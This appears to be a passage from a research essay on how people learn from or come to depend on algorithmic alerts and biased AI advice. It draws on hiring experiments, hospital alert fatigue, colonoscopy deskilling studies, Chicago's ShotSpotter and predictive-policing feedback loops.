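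Selective adherence could also reflect learning. Someone who already believes that a group performs badly may be sincerely persuaded by a negative prediction about one of its members, rather than using it as an excuse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the advice changed people's beliefs or only what they were willing to do.

In the hiring study, AI advice that went against stereotypes had a large effect, which would be unlikely if such advice only freed people to act on biases they already had. Even among participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant, a severe bias that went against the usual stereotypes about race and status changed choices by 49 points on average, compared with only 4 points when the bias matched those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people found the stereotypical bias more obvious, so a wish not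 to discriminate may protect them mainly against the kinds of discrimination they know to look for. The comparison was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, also found that people follow advice both towards and against stereotypes. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe the characters of young white men and women in photographs. The words were stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. Working alone, participants showed a moderate bias towards the stereotypes. They then did the task with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes strengthened the bias, and recommendations that went against them reversed it.

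Allan and colleagues conclude that the stereotypical advice was more persuasive. In their second experiment, the bias in people's choices was 46% as large as the AI's when the AI followed the stereotypes, and 29% as large when it went against them. That would fit the idea of licensing, but the measure doesn't subtract the bias people started with, so it can make stereotypical advice look more persuasive even when both kinds move people equally far. Suppose someone starts with a stereotypical bias of 1, the AI has a bias of 10 in one direction or the other, and either kind of advice moves her by 4. Stereotypical advice takes her to 5, which is 50% of the AI's bias, and the opposite advice takes her to 3 in the other direction, which is 30%.

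The gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person instead of the computer highlighting words. Descriptions that went against stereotypes persuaded participants more than highlighted words that did so. Neutral descriptions removed participants' original bias in one experiment but not in another, where participants were less willing to choose the neutral words.

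These studies make it unlikely that licensing, in which people act more freely on a bias they already have, explains everything people do with biased advice. They do not show that people learned a new bias from the advice, because in both the hiring and the character experiments the recommendations were still on the screen. Participants could have been following whatever advice they saw, whichever group it favored, without having any bias of their own.

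The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers turn the advice off. To test them, researchers could randomly assign people to alerts that fit a stereotype, alerts that contradict it, or no alerts, then have everyone judge the same new cases without a machine. They could then compare each group that had alerts with the group that never did.

| | While the alerts are on | After they stop |
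|---|---|---|
| Teaching, alerts fit the stereotype | More stereotypical decisions | Some of the increase remains |
| Teaching, alerts contradict it | Less stereotypical decisions | Some of the decrease remains |
| Licensing, alerts fit the stereotype | More stereotypical decisions | No difference |
| Licensing, alerts contradict it | Little difference | No difference |

Sim and colleagues tested both images that fitted a stereotype and images that contradicted it. They measured people's associations after exposure, not their decisions, and found a change only when the images contradicted the stereotype. Glickman and Sharot tested judgments, but only with images that fitted the stereotype. Licensing alone would not predict either result, though both come from brief exposure to pictures.

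An operator's bias could outlast the alerts even if they taught her nothing about the cases. If she had used them as an excuse, she might keep doing so after they stop, by telling herself or her manager that the software always found more fraud in group A. Researchers could test for this by varying whether people have to justify their decisions. An excuse matters most when somebody may ask for one, so a bias that also appears in anonymous estimates of how common fraud is would suggest that people had learned it from the alerts.

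Researchers could also measure people's stereotypes some weeks beforehand. If alerts mainly make people feel free to act on bias they already have, those with the strongest stereotypes should change most. In the hiring study, neither association scores nor stated beliefs about race made a detectable difference to how people responded to the AI, which is some evidence against this explanation. Invented groups, like those in Bai, Fiske and Griffiths's game, would offer a cleaner test because nobody has stereotypes about them beforehand. Any bias that remained would have to come from the alerts, although that would not show how much of a bias about real groups came from alerts.

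What an employer should do after withdrawing a skewed system depends on how the alerts affected operators. If operators learned a false pattern from the alerts, they need accurate figures and practice on representative cases, and the employer needs to check that their decisions change. If the alerts gave them an excuse to act on a bias they already had, withdrawing the system may bring decisions about benefit claims or police stops back to where they were before. Those earlier decisions may not have been fair, and operators would have the same excuse again if the next system had the same skew.

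## How clinicians learn to dismiss alerts or to anticipate them

In the hiring experiment, people mostly went along with a biased AI. Hospitals more often have the opposite problem, because clinicians override many alerts, closing them without following the suggestion. The same skewed alerts can have either effect. An operator who confirms many alerts about one group may come to expect the problem there, but if most of those alerts turn out to be false, she may stop taking them seriously.

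A hypothetical monitor warns nurses when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. Younger and older patients are equally likely to become this ill, and the monitor detects the same share of cases in both groups, but it raises three times as many false alarms for older patients.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Days monitored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days of real danger | 50 | 50 |
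| Of these, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Safe days flagged | 95 | 285 |
| All alerts | 135 | 325 |
| Precision | 29.6% | 12.3% |

A nurse who goes by the number of alerts will think older patients are in danger more than twice as often as younger ones. If she goes by the emergencies she has confirmed, she will correctly conclude that the groups are equally at risk. If she goes by how often the alerts are right, she will take alerts on older patients less seriously and may be slow to reach one who is in danger.

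### From false alarms to routine overrides

Low precision is the simplest reason to dismiss alerts. People respond less to an alarm that has often been false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Responding less can be sensible. If each check takes ten minutes and one alert in a hundred is real, a nurse with six patients may do more good by ignoring most alerts.

Clinicians may also respond to alerts at about the same rate as alerts prove useful, a habit called probability matching. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest this as one explanation for low response rates. Probability matching is a poor strategy for a clinician who can't tell real alerts from false ones. If 10 of 100 alerts are real and she acts on 10 at random, she will on average catch one real problem and miss nine. She would do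 better to check every alert if the problem is serious enough to justify the effort, and otherwise to check none.

Repetition makes alerts even less useful. A system may show the same warning every time a doctor renews a prescription, even though she considered it the first time and nothing has changed. When several alerts appear during one visit, she also has less time to find the one that matters. Eventually she may close them by reflex. Ancker and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians under time pressure mishandled some alerts by responding automatically.

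One study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. Their computer system had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians also typically got almost 1,000 drug warnings a year and accepted practically none.

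More than a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five percentage points more repeats a clinician received, and 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. If these effects multiply, a clinician with one more reminder per visit and ten percentage points more repeats than a colleague would have an acceptance rate about 43% lower.

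The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference, but annual totals are a crude measure of workload because they don't show how rushed each visit was. The results also compare clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that any clinician became less responsive as her own alerts increased.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians got used to reminders. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. By late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and in an earlier study they cite, clinicians' responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

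Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for that patient, while those who accepted it the first time overrode 52%. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. The difference could reflect habit, but a good reason to override an alert often still applies when the alert repeats, as when a patient who refuses a vaccine in March will probably refuse it again in June.

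Ancker and colleagues also quote an override rate of 49–96%, but that range comes from a review published in 2006 and may not describe today's systems. More recent reviews suggest the problem remains. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than those who got fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the wards with the most alerts may have differed in other ways.

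Wearable monitors cause similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms that could have been real, and some turned alarms off because earlier experience had exhausted them.

A high override rate alone does not show that clinicians have learned to distrust alerts, because many overrides are correct and some clinicians distrust a system before they have seen it make a mistake. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors invented cases of possible urinary infection. Some doctors saw the result of a familiar dipstick test, and others saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI described as equally accurate. About a third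 of those shown the AI's predictions ignored them, although they had no experience of its errors.

### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, whose 2006 work Ancker and colleagues cite, distinguish compliance, which is an operator's trust in a system when it sounds, from reliance, which is trust in it when it is quiet. A nurse who complies goes to the patient when the monitor sounds. A nurse who relies on the monitor does something else while it is silent, because she expects it to sound if something goes wrong.

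Clinicians have reason to comply less with alerts when many are false, and to rely less on the absence of an alert when the system misses problems. In the ward example, an alert is much less likely to be right for an older patient than for a younger one, but the absence of an alert is almost equally reassuring for both. Danger is present on 1.2% of the days without an alert for younger patients and 1.5% for older ones. A well-informed nurse would therefore respond differently to alerts in the two groups but treat days without an alert much the same.

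The benefits office had the reverse problem. Its alerts were equally precise in both groups, but its software missed more of the fraud in group B. Nurses are more likely than benefits staff to find out about missed cases, because a patient in danger usually gets visibly worse.

Clinicians may also misjudge how informative a negative result is. Huang and colleagues described both the dipstick and the AI as having a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the probability to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but gave too little weight to a negative prediction from the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics as a result. Doctors who discount an explicit negative prediction may also get little reassurance from the absence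 of an alert, although the two are not equivalent.

Clinicians who have stopped relying on alerts may report no alert fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said their hospital's system gave no effective alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". If a survey asked only how tired staff were of alerts, its results could therefore look the same whether the system worked well or staff dismissed it completely.

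### What the dismissal attaches to

Whether a nurse learns to dismiss one group's alerts or all alerts affects a patient's chance of getting a response. Suppose the nurse in the ward example cannot tell which alerts are real, so she responds at a rate equal to their precision, the share that are real. If she tracks precision separately for each group, she will respond to about 30% of alerts on younger patients and 12% of those on older patients. If she tracks only the monitor's overall precision, she will respond to 17% of alerts in each group.

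| Real emergencies she responds to, out of 40 flagged in each group | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| She judges each group's alerts separately | 12 | 5 |
| She judges all alerts together | 7 | 7 |

In the first case, the monitor's false alarms on older patients harm only those patients. In the second, the false alarms harm younger patients too, and a comparison of response rates would show no difference between the groups.

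Ancker and colleagues found some evidence that clinicians do not dismiss all alerts alike. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, even though clinicians overall overrode almost every drug warning. If useless drug warnings had taught them to ignore all alerts, we would expect them to have accepted fewer reminders. However, the researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this result, such as these clinicians having more patients who take many drugs.

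They also cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Pharmacists may have become more attentive to the remaining alerts, but removing alerts that they always override would lower the rate even if their behavior didn't change. If such alerts made up half of the original total, removing them would account for the entire fall.

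There seems to be no direct evidence on whether clinicians dismiss alerts more readily for patients of a particular race, sex or age. Ancker and colleagues calculated one acceptance rate for each clinician, so their results cannot be used to compare groups of patients. A study would need to record which patient each alert concerned and check whether at least a sample of the alerts were right. Without that check, a nurse who overrides more alerts on older patients might look biased when she has only noticed that more of those alerts are false.

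It is also unclear how much of this would remain after a hospital removed the system. A nurse may have learned to discount the signs that used to set off alerts, such as a fast pulse in an older patient. This carry-over would run in the opposite direction from the bias that Vicente and Matute found, because she would be less inclined to see a problem in the cases that used to trigger alerts.

### Anticipating a model that nobody was supposed to follow

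Clinicians can also learn to predict what a system will flag. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, describes a case that Jethro Kwong and colleagues reported in 2024. Nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard ran a clinic there for hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling that can be a sign of a blockage. She saw up to 100 children a month and read their ultrasounds to decide who needed an invasive scan. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how serious each case was.

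The model was in a silent trial, meaning researchers ran it on current patients without letting it influence their care. Over time, Rickard noticed that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. The share of children she sent for the invasive scan fell from 80% to 58% over three years.

Kwong and colleagues call this "induced belief revision" and distinguish two kinds. Data-induced revision comes from collecting and labelling the cases used to build a model. Labelling hundreds of ultrasounds, for example, could teach someone to read them better even if the model were never used. In model-induced revision, the clinician learns from the model itself, by repeatedly seeing cases together with its outputs until they can predict its output for a new case.

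If the model really played no part in decisions about care, Rickard was not simply following it, which makes her case closer to learning than most others in medicine. It suggests that a system can change clinicians' decisions before a hospital officially starts using it. SickKids attributes the fall in scans directly to her exposure to the model, but one clinician with no comparison group cannot establish that. Three more years of practice, changing medical opinion about when to scan, or a different mix of patients could have produced the same fall.

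A lower scan rate also does not show whether she had become better at telling serious cases from mild ones or only stricter about ordering scans. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the children she no longer scanned had a blockage.

The case is a problem for researchers who test medical AI. The SickKids team planned to move from the silent trial to a clinical one. If clinicians in the comparison group have already learned the model's pattern, they will perform more like those using it, and the trial will understate how much the model could help clinicians who have never seen it. Rickard's team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model, especially when one person provides most of the care.

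### Reminders that taught little

Older trials of reminders offer a contrast. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders*, tested a system that prompted physicians to do things they might forget, such as checking potassium levels in a patient on diuretics. One group of trainee physicians had the reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped. *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* (Tang, 1999), a commentary, says the physicians responded about twice as often with the reminders as without them.

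The first group lost its reminders halfway through, but the overall ratio does not show how far those physicians went back to their old behaviour. Suppose that physicians took 50% of the suggested actions with reminders and 25% without. The 25% is an average of physicians who had not yet had reminders and physicians who had just lost them. If both were at 25%, none of the improvement lasted. If the first were at 17% and the second at 33%, half of it lasted. All of it could have lasted only if physicians who had not yet had reminders took none of the suggested actions.

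McDonald's explanation for the lapses makes a large lasting effect unlikely. He concluded that physicians had overlooked things they meant to do, and their training made no difference to how much the reminders helped. A physician who already knows to check the potassium learns little from a reminder, and she is likely to start forgetting again when the reminders stop. That would be dependence, meaning that she needs the tool's help to do something she still knows how to do.

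A later study, *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), fits this account. The researchers added references to the medical literature to some of the reminders and kept copies of the articles close at hand. Reminders made physicians respond more often, but the references did not increase the effect or lead them to read the articles. The physicians seem to have used the reminders as prompts to act rather than as lessons. Rickard had more to learn from her model because reading an ultrasound takes judgement, and the model gave her another assessment of each one.

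### Colonoscopy with the AI off

Dependence is hard to tell apart from deskilling, as a study of colonoscopy illustrates. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

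In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the software off. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. But that study was a before-and-after comparison with no comparison centres without AI, and other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI.

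In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

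Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the software on, which is also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. An earlier trial found that this software increases detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, detection with the software on should have been about 34%. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients could have reduced detection whether or not the software was on. Deskilling could have done so too, because the software can mark only what the doctor points the camera at.

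Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI on some days makes doctors perform worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two will make AI look more helpful than it is. This is a weakness of such trials, but the study cannot show how much of the reported benefit comes from it.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors who have AI may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating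 and call for rigorous trials.

A trial in Norway removed the AI completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages for the two countries are not directly comparable.

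| Colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its baseline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because doctors there were still using AI on other days. If so, the decline reflected dependence more than deskilling. A doctor who expects help from the software may look less carefully on a day when it is off, then return to her old habits once she knows it won't be back.

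The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had made no detectable difference to what they found, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to change. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial again had no group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

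AI may have a different effect on people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six doctors performed after training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the three who had trained without it found them in 30.3%. The AI was the same product that the Polish centres in the other study used.

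This looks like useful learning. The doctors who had trained with AI also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they had learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only three doctors with three others, so one or two naturally careful doctors could account for the difference.

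None of these studies shows that doctors learned a skewed pattern from the AI, but colonoscopy would be a good place to look for one. In a letter printed with that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that AI helps doctors less in finding serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see, and that doctors who use it start looking for its marks instead of for polyps. A doctor who has learned to look for what the AI marks should miss serrated polyps in particular once the AI is off, whereas deskilling should make her miss more polyps of every kind.

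Budzyń and colleagues left the main kind of serrated polyp out of their detection rate, so their result cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Orzeszko and colleagues counted these polyps. The doctors who had trained with AI found them in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the doctors who had not. This is the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov fear, though it comes from the same six doctors.

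## Police responses to gunshot alerts and crime forecasts

Some Chicago police officers have written in their reports that an area's past gunshot alerts made them suspicious of a person there, even though they were not responding to a current alert. The alerts came from ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones around the city to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a bang came from and whether it was a gunshot, and a company employee listens to the recording before alerting the police. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined what followed 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021.

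Officers recorded evidence of a gun offence after 4,556 gunshot alerts, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. They documented at least one street stop under the alert's number for 1,056 alerts (2.1%), and 152 of those alerts led to a stop that recovered a gun.

These figures describe officers following alerts. The Inspector General also searched the written accounts of stops for mentions of the system and found 1,366 that matched no alert number. Staff read 72 of them, and in ten the officers cited the area's general record of alerts to explain why they stopped someone or what they did next.

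One officer was patrolling "an area known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" when he approached a car parked too far from the kerb. A passenger with trembling hands adjusted his waistband and bent forward. The officer patted him down and found no weapon. In another case, a man with a heavy object in his pocket shouted obscenities at officers. They said they thought the object might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but they found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran away and threw a gun onto a roof.

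An operator who had learned a pattern might do this, because the suspicion depended on where past alerts had occurred. But the system was still producing new alerts, so the reports do not measure carry-over.

### A belief or a justification

Ten reports are too few to show how common the practice was. If the 72 were representative, about 190 of the 1,366 would give such a reason, with a margin of error from roughly 100 to 320. But they may not be representative, because the Inspector General took one report per district per quarter, regardless of how many each district had produced. The search would also have missed any officer who had past alerts in mind but wrote only "high-crime area".

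The reports also cannot show whether the alerts changed what officers believed. Officers write these reports partly to justify a stop, which in the United States requires reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself to establish reasonable suspicion but can count towards it. An officer who would have stopped someone anyway therefore has a reason to mention the alerts, much as people in the teacher experiment may have used a prediction to excuse a stereotype.

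Because the sensors were installed gradually, researchers could test whether alerts changed officers' decisions to stop people or only how they wrote up the stops. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) used the system's eleven phases of expansion between 2012 and 2018 to test whether it reduced shootings, and found no effect. Researchers could use the same phases to see whether stops with no current alert became more common in districts that had sensors than in districts still waiting for them. If alerts only gave officers something to write, the wording of the reports should change but the number of stops should not. If the number rose and a smaller share of stops produced a weapon, officers had probably begun to accept weaker evidence. They might have done so because they felt freer to act, so researchers would also need to ask them how common they thought gunfire was.

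The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Chicago on behalf of people whom officers had stopped or arrested after gunshot alerts. Its *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that officers regularly cited past alerts as a false justification for stops. According to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*, the city agreed in August 2025 to pay $90,000 to two men who said officers had stopped them improperly. The settlement does not establish why the officers acted as they did.

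### Where the sensors were

Chicago had sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts. Those 12 accounted for 99.4% of the alerts that the Inspector General could place on a map. Elsewhere the police depended mainly on people calling 911, and most gunfire doesn't lead to a call. The Inspector General cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 for only 12.4% of gunfire incidents.

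Gunshot sensors can make one area look more violent than another with the same amount of gunfire. The Inspector General cites a study of St Louis by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, which found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the city installed ShotSpotter. If two neighbourhoods had equal gunfire but only one had sensors, an increase of that size would mean 180 police responses in that neighbourhood for every 100 in the other.

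According to the complaint, 80% of Black residents of Chicago lived in areas with sensors, compared with 65% of Latino and 30% of white residents. Engadget's *Lawsuit accuses Chicago authorities of misusing gunshot detection system* reports the company's reply that it and its clients choose coverage areas based on past gunfire and homicides. If so, part of the difference in alerts reflected a real difference in gunfire, but the sensors would still have exaggerated it. If the covered neighbourhood had twice as much gunfire as the other, the same 80% increase would give it 3.6 times as many police responses.

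Officers could also describe nearly any street in the covered area as one with frequent alerts. According to the complaint, the average was 379 alerts per square mile a year, or about one a day. An officer who says a stop took place among frequent alerts may therefore be saying little more than that it took place where the city had installed microphones.

### When officers find nothing

SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, denies that most alerts were false. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, it argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. Officers may find nothing because they arrived late, had little time to search, or came after the shooter had picked up the shell casings. The company says only 0.5% of its alerts across all customers are false.

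An alert can be correct even if officers find no evidence, but the company's precision figure depends on the police reporting mistakes. The complaint alleges that the company counts an alert as wrong only if a police department complains and the company agrees, and that Chicago's police reported no false alerts over nearly six months in 2021. The system's precision could therefore be anywhere between roughly 9% and 99.5%, and the city's records cannot narrow that range much.

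An officer who answers 100 alerts in an area and finds evidence of gunfire after nine could believe that the area had 100 shootings, nine, or any number in between. The complaint says that police policy told officers to treat every alert as real gunfire, which would push them towards believing there were 100.

SoundThinking also argues that officers would quickly lose confidence in the alerts if they kept leading to dead ends. Hospitals see this cry-wolf effect with their alarms. But a nurse can usually tell whether an alarm was right by checking the patient, while an officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether the alert was right. Officers' continued trust is therefore weak evidence that the alerts were accurate.

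Missed shootings also skew the alert record. Type Investigations (2024) reported that ShotSpotter routinely failed to detect shootings inside its coverage area. According to the complaint, the city's contract penalised the company for missed or misplaced gunshots but never for false alerts. That would give the company a reason to set a low threshold for alerts, and the extra false alerts would occur only in districts with sensors.

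### Evidence against a racial effect

The best evidence against a racial effect comes from a comparison with 911 calls. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement*, found that Chicago police made more stops and arrests nearby soon after both gunshot alerts and calls about gunfire. In most comparisons, the relative effects of alerts and calls were similar across racial groups, and the exceptions had no clear pattern. The researchers conclude that gunshot detection may not add to the racial disparities that police responses to gunfire already produce.

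This makes it less likely that officers treated alerts in a more discriminatory way than calls. But if each alert has the same effect wherever it falls, districts with many more alerts will still have more stops. The method also detects stops that happen soon after an alert, so it would miss a stop made weeks later by an officer who remembers that the street used to have many alerts. The study therefore provides more evidence about how officers follow alerts than about what they learn from them.

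### After the microphones went off

Chicago stopped using the system on 23 September 2024, according to a police statement reported by CBS News (2024). Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes growing frustration in June 2026 that the mayor had still not replaced it. Thousands of officers had worked with the alerts and then lost them, while colleagues in other districts had seldom received any. That contrast should make Chicago one of the best places to measure carry-over, but there seems to be no published study of stops or arrests after the shut-off.

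The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares response times in police beats, the small areas that officers patrol, before and after the shut-off. Responses to the most urgent calls, excluding gunshots, became 4.2 minutes faster in beats that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that this compares summer with winter, and that the beats without sensors are not comparable because they have much less crime. The project had also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, and found that responses became 2.4 minutes faster in beats that had had sensors and 1.1 minutes faster in the others. That comparison accounts for the seasons but not for the difference in crime.

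Data on stops exist. WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides in Neighborhoods* (2025) reports that the sociologist Rob Vargas, who leads the project, used the number of stops in each beat to identify crime hotspots for an earlier version of this analysis. But comparing stops before and after September 2024 would not be enough. Officers who no longer had to answer alerts may have had more time to stop people for other reasons. Crime also fell across the city. And when the City of Chicago (2024) announced the withdrawal, it promised new police training, which could have changed how officers made stops.

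A better test would compare officers working in the same place. Some officers now patrolling a beat that had sensors will have worked there for years with alerts, and others will have transferred from districts without them. If the first group stops more people per shift than equally experienced newcomers, and finds weapons in a smaller share of stops, that would be evidence of carry-over. The newcomers know the area less well, so researchers would also need to compare officers who transferred between districts that never had sensors. Reading new stop reports would be an easier first step. An officer who cites a street's history of alerts in 2026 is relying on alerts that ended in 2024, although the officer may believe the history still matters or may only be using it to justify the stop.

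### Forecasts that depend on patrols

Crime forecasting software can create a similar pattern, though it depends less on uneven sensor placement. The software predicts which places will have the most crime, and the department sends officers there. The officers record the crime they find, and those records go into the next forecast. A place with more patrols will then have more recorded crime even if it has no more crime than anywhere else.

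In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities used. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, PredPol raises the predicted risk near each recorded crime for a while. Lum and Isaac used historical crime data from Oakland, California, and public health surveys to estimate where people were likely to use drugs. When new records came from patrols, the forecasts moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

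Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with a simple mathematical model. The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball and puts it back, then goes to area A if it was red or area B if it was black. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that colour. The balls represent recorded crime, so each crime she records makes her more likely to be sent back to the same area.

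Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. She should spend half her time in each, but the urn doesn't move her towards an equal split. If she starts with one ball of each colour, her long-run share of time in A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Chance in the early draws determines that share, and the later records always seem to support it.

Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. She should spend about 52% of her time in B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that she will end up spending all of it there.

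This result describes the distant future, so it is less alarming than it can sound. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and both colours grow at their average rates, B would take about 290,000 daily visits, or nearly 800 years, to reach two-thirds of the balls. Over an officer's career, chance would therefore matter far more than the small difference in crime.

The process is much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol. One simulation by Ensign and colleagues used the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn. Their estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on these rates, the first neighbourhood should get 57% of patrols. It starts with 62%, and on the urn's average path its share rises to about 76% after a year and 94% after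 1,000 days.

Crimes that residents report greatly reduce the skew, because people can call the police wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both reflect the true rates, the first neighbourhood's share settles at about 60%, only three percentage points too high. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly have to find themselves.

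### Correcting the records but not the memory

Ensign and colleagues also propose that the department correct the data for its next forecast by leaving out some of the crimes police discover, with a larger share left out for areas they visit more often. If an officer spends 90% of her time in area A and 10% in area B, the department would drop 90% of the crimes she discovers in A and 10% of those she discovers in B.

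| 100 days of patrols | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days the officer spends there | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of finding a crime each day | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes she finds | 9 | 1.1 |
| Share of records the department keeps | 10% | 90% |
| Records in the next forecast | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Before the correction, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B. Afterwards, the records match the true ratio of 10 to 11. The method works much like dividing the fraud counts by the software's sensitivity, but it is easier to use because a department knows where it sent its officers. In simulations with PredPol, it moved the average forecast close to the correct split, though individual forecasts still varied a lot.

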